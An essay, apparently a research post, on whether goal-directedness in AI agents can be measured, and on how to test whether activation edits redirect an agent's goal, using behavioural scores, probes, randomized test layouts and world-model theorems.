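In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They argue that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits the researcher's formal model, not an underlying property of the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard's case against behavioural methods is mainly about MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which scores how well a goal predicts a system's actions. To calculate the score, a researcher has to specify the goal and model the system's surroundings. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that both steps involve choices that the system's behaviour doesn't determine, and that the score can fail even after the researcher has made them.

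Some of their examples describe situations in which no test could work. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese may act just like one that is wandering. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, we again learn nothing from its choices. These cases show that some mazes are useless for testing, and a researcher can avoid them by making sure the outcome depends on what the agent does.

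The point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. We could replace the cheese with cream cheese or withhold it until tomorrow, but each test would leave finer distinctions open. No experiment can completely describe a goal. But we can still tell whether an edit redirected a car from the station to the bakery if our tests distinguish those two destinations, even if they don't show whether the car would go to a café instead.

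Their last behavioural example has two mice in one maze. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may be making a similar guess about the second. Modelling each mouse's beliefs about the other quickly becomes too much to compute. In a laboratory, the researcher can script one mouse's moves and treat it as part of the maze. But she won't learn from this how an edited agent behaves among people and other agents who respond to it, so the objection stands for most practical uses.

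Rajcic and Søgaard argue against internal methods. They say that different systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways, so a probe that finds the goal in one system may miss it in another. They also argue that a goal can depend on things outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while representing it only as something yellow.

They support the first point with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. They acknowledge that this could reflect the type of classifier they used.

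The experiment is weak evidence about goals. Sorting points into two groups doesn't involve choosing means to an end, and raw weights are hard to compare because two networks can do exactly the same calculation with their units in a different order. An editor also doesn't need a probe that works on every network. Mini and colleagues had to find the cheese-tracking channels in only one network, and they could check their choice by changing those channels and watching the mouse. An editor can also easily test whether a mouse seeks something yellow by putting a yellow object that isn't cheese in the maze.

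Researchers can also combine the two methods to offset some of the weaknesses of each. A behavioural score can't easily distinguish an agent with no goal from one that has a goal but is mistaken about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's internal map of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches are probably luck, since a wrong map will sometimes make a wrong move look right. The reconstruction is also imperfect, since the agent's moves overall fitted the real grid slightly better (about 87%) than the reconstructed one (82.5%). Still, the result gives a reason to attribute many of the errors to poor information instead of the lack of a goal.

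Rajcic and Søgaard's remaining point is that every result depends on which outcomes and surroundings the researcher chose to consider. They accept that such measures can be useful in practice if researchers are open about these choices.

### An edit with a range

An edit may work for some obstacles, contexts and delays and fail for others. We can then describe the range of conditions in which the system pursues the new target, instead of giving a single verdict.

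Even an ordinary agent succeeds more often on some grids than on others. GPT-OSS-20B chose a best move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. It always chose a best move on grids with no obstacles, but only 66.6% of the time in mazes without loops. The instruction to reach the goal square was the same throughout. An edited agent that does worse in mazes than in the open may therefore just be a poor navigator, so we should compare it with an agent given the same target in the normal way.

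Suppose two edits are both meant to send a car to the bakery. We can score each test by adapting the recovery formula from activation patching:

score = (edited − unedited) / (instructed − unedited)

where each term is the share of trials in which that car does what the bakery requires. The instructed car has the bakery as its ordinary destination, so an edit that scores 1 works as well as an instruction. The figures here are invented:

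| Test | Edit 1 | Edit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a new street | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Go round one closed street | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Drive 2 km away from the bakery first | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Book a parking space near the bakery | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Continue for ten minutes after the edit ends | 0.00 | 0.45 |

The first edit is better for short trips, but it barely works when the car has to drive away from the bakery or make a different kind of decision. The second is less reliable on easy trips but generalizes much better. Its average score is higher (0.62 against 0.41), but the average depends on which tests we include. With six more tests like the first two, the first edit would have the higher average. Reporting all the scores for each edit is more useful, much as Lee and McShea kept persistence and plasticity separate.

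A graded result doesn't remove the difference in kind, because one edit can contain some of each. In the ring-shaped corridor, the bias edit added 8 to the log odds of going right in all three layouts, while the goal edit added 8 on the open ring, 0 with the wall and −8 after the swap. An edit that combined half of each would add

- 4 + 4 = 8 on the open ring
- 4 + 0 = 4 with the wall
- 4 − 4 = 0 after the swap

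All three edits look identical on the open ring. Across the layouts, though, we can split the combined edit into a part that stays constant and a part that depends on where the actions lead. These parts differ in kind, but an edit can mix them in any proportion.

### Enough reflexes to pass

Another weakness of any finite set of tests is that a large enough collection of reflexes could pass it. An edited car could pass tests on five known layouts with five reflexes, one for each, and a sixth layout would require only one more.

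A classic version of this problem concerns intelligence. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that two systems could match in everything they do and would do, yet differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent, because they process information differently. His example is a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would but has no intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows what it lacks. On Block's view, if a collection of reflexes matched a planner in every possible situation, we would have to look inside to tell them apart.

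Real collections of reflexes are unlikely to match a planner everywhere. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* leaves open whether "heuristic grab-bags" can reliably achieve complicated goals in diverse environments. A commenter on that post points out that a maze-solver with good rules of thumb and one that searches systematically may behave the same on every maze someone has tried, but not on all mazes.

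The researcher can use this by choosing her layouts at random after the edit is final. Twenty streets that can each be open or closed give 2^20 = 1,048,576 layouts. If the car's reflexes handle 95% of them and fail on the rest, it has about an 8% chance of passing 50 random tests (0.95^50 = 0.077). If they handle only half, it has practically no chance. Passing all 50 is therefore good evidence that the car can handle most layouts of this kind, but not that it could handle a different town.

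Richens and colleagues prove something about what a system that passes many tests must contain. They consider agents that receive a goal made up of several steps, and they call the number of steps its depth. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, an agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Someone who knows only the agent's choices can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with

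error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.75 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 for goals of depth 11 and 0.06 for goals of depth 101.

The method offers the agent two incompatible goals and assumes that it picks the one it is more likely to achieve. Suppose a mouse on an icy floor has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chooses, and we can ask it to aim for a certain number of successes in ten attempts. A perfect agent would prefer "at least 8" (a 53% chance) to "at most 7", but would prefer "at most 8" to "at least 9" (a 24% chance). The point at which it switches gives a rough estimate of how slippery the ice is.

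So if a collection of reflexes passed enough tests of this kind, it would contain a model of the world, in the sense that we could extract one from its choices. That makes the collection harder to dismiss as mere reflexes. But Richens and colleagues prove that we can't learn anything useful about the probabilities from tests that end after a single action, even if the agent performs perfectly. The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption.

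But the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to choose its actions, since the information could be spread across an enormous table of responses. The theorem also applies only to agents that can pursue many goals on request, so it may not cover a maze mouse with one edited target.

The size of an edit is more direct evidence. Mini and colleagues could redirect the mouse by changing a single activation. One number can't hold a separate response for every junction in thousands of mazes, so the network must already have contained whatever turned that number into suitable moves. Even if that was a collection of reflexes, it could take a new target, much like the goal-conditioned reflexes proposed for the Craftax agent. A transplant of 50,000 weights, however, has room for many new responses. The larger the edit, the more layouts a researcher should try before concluding that it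 changed a goal.
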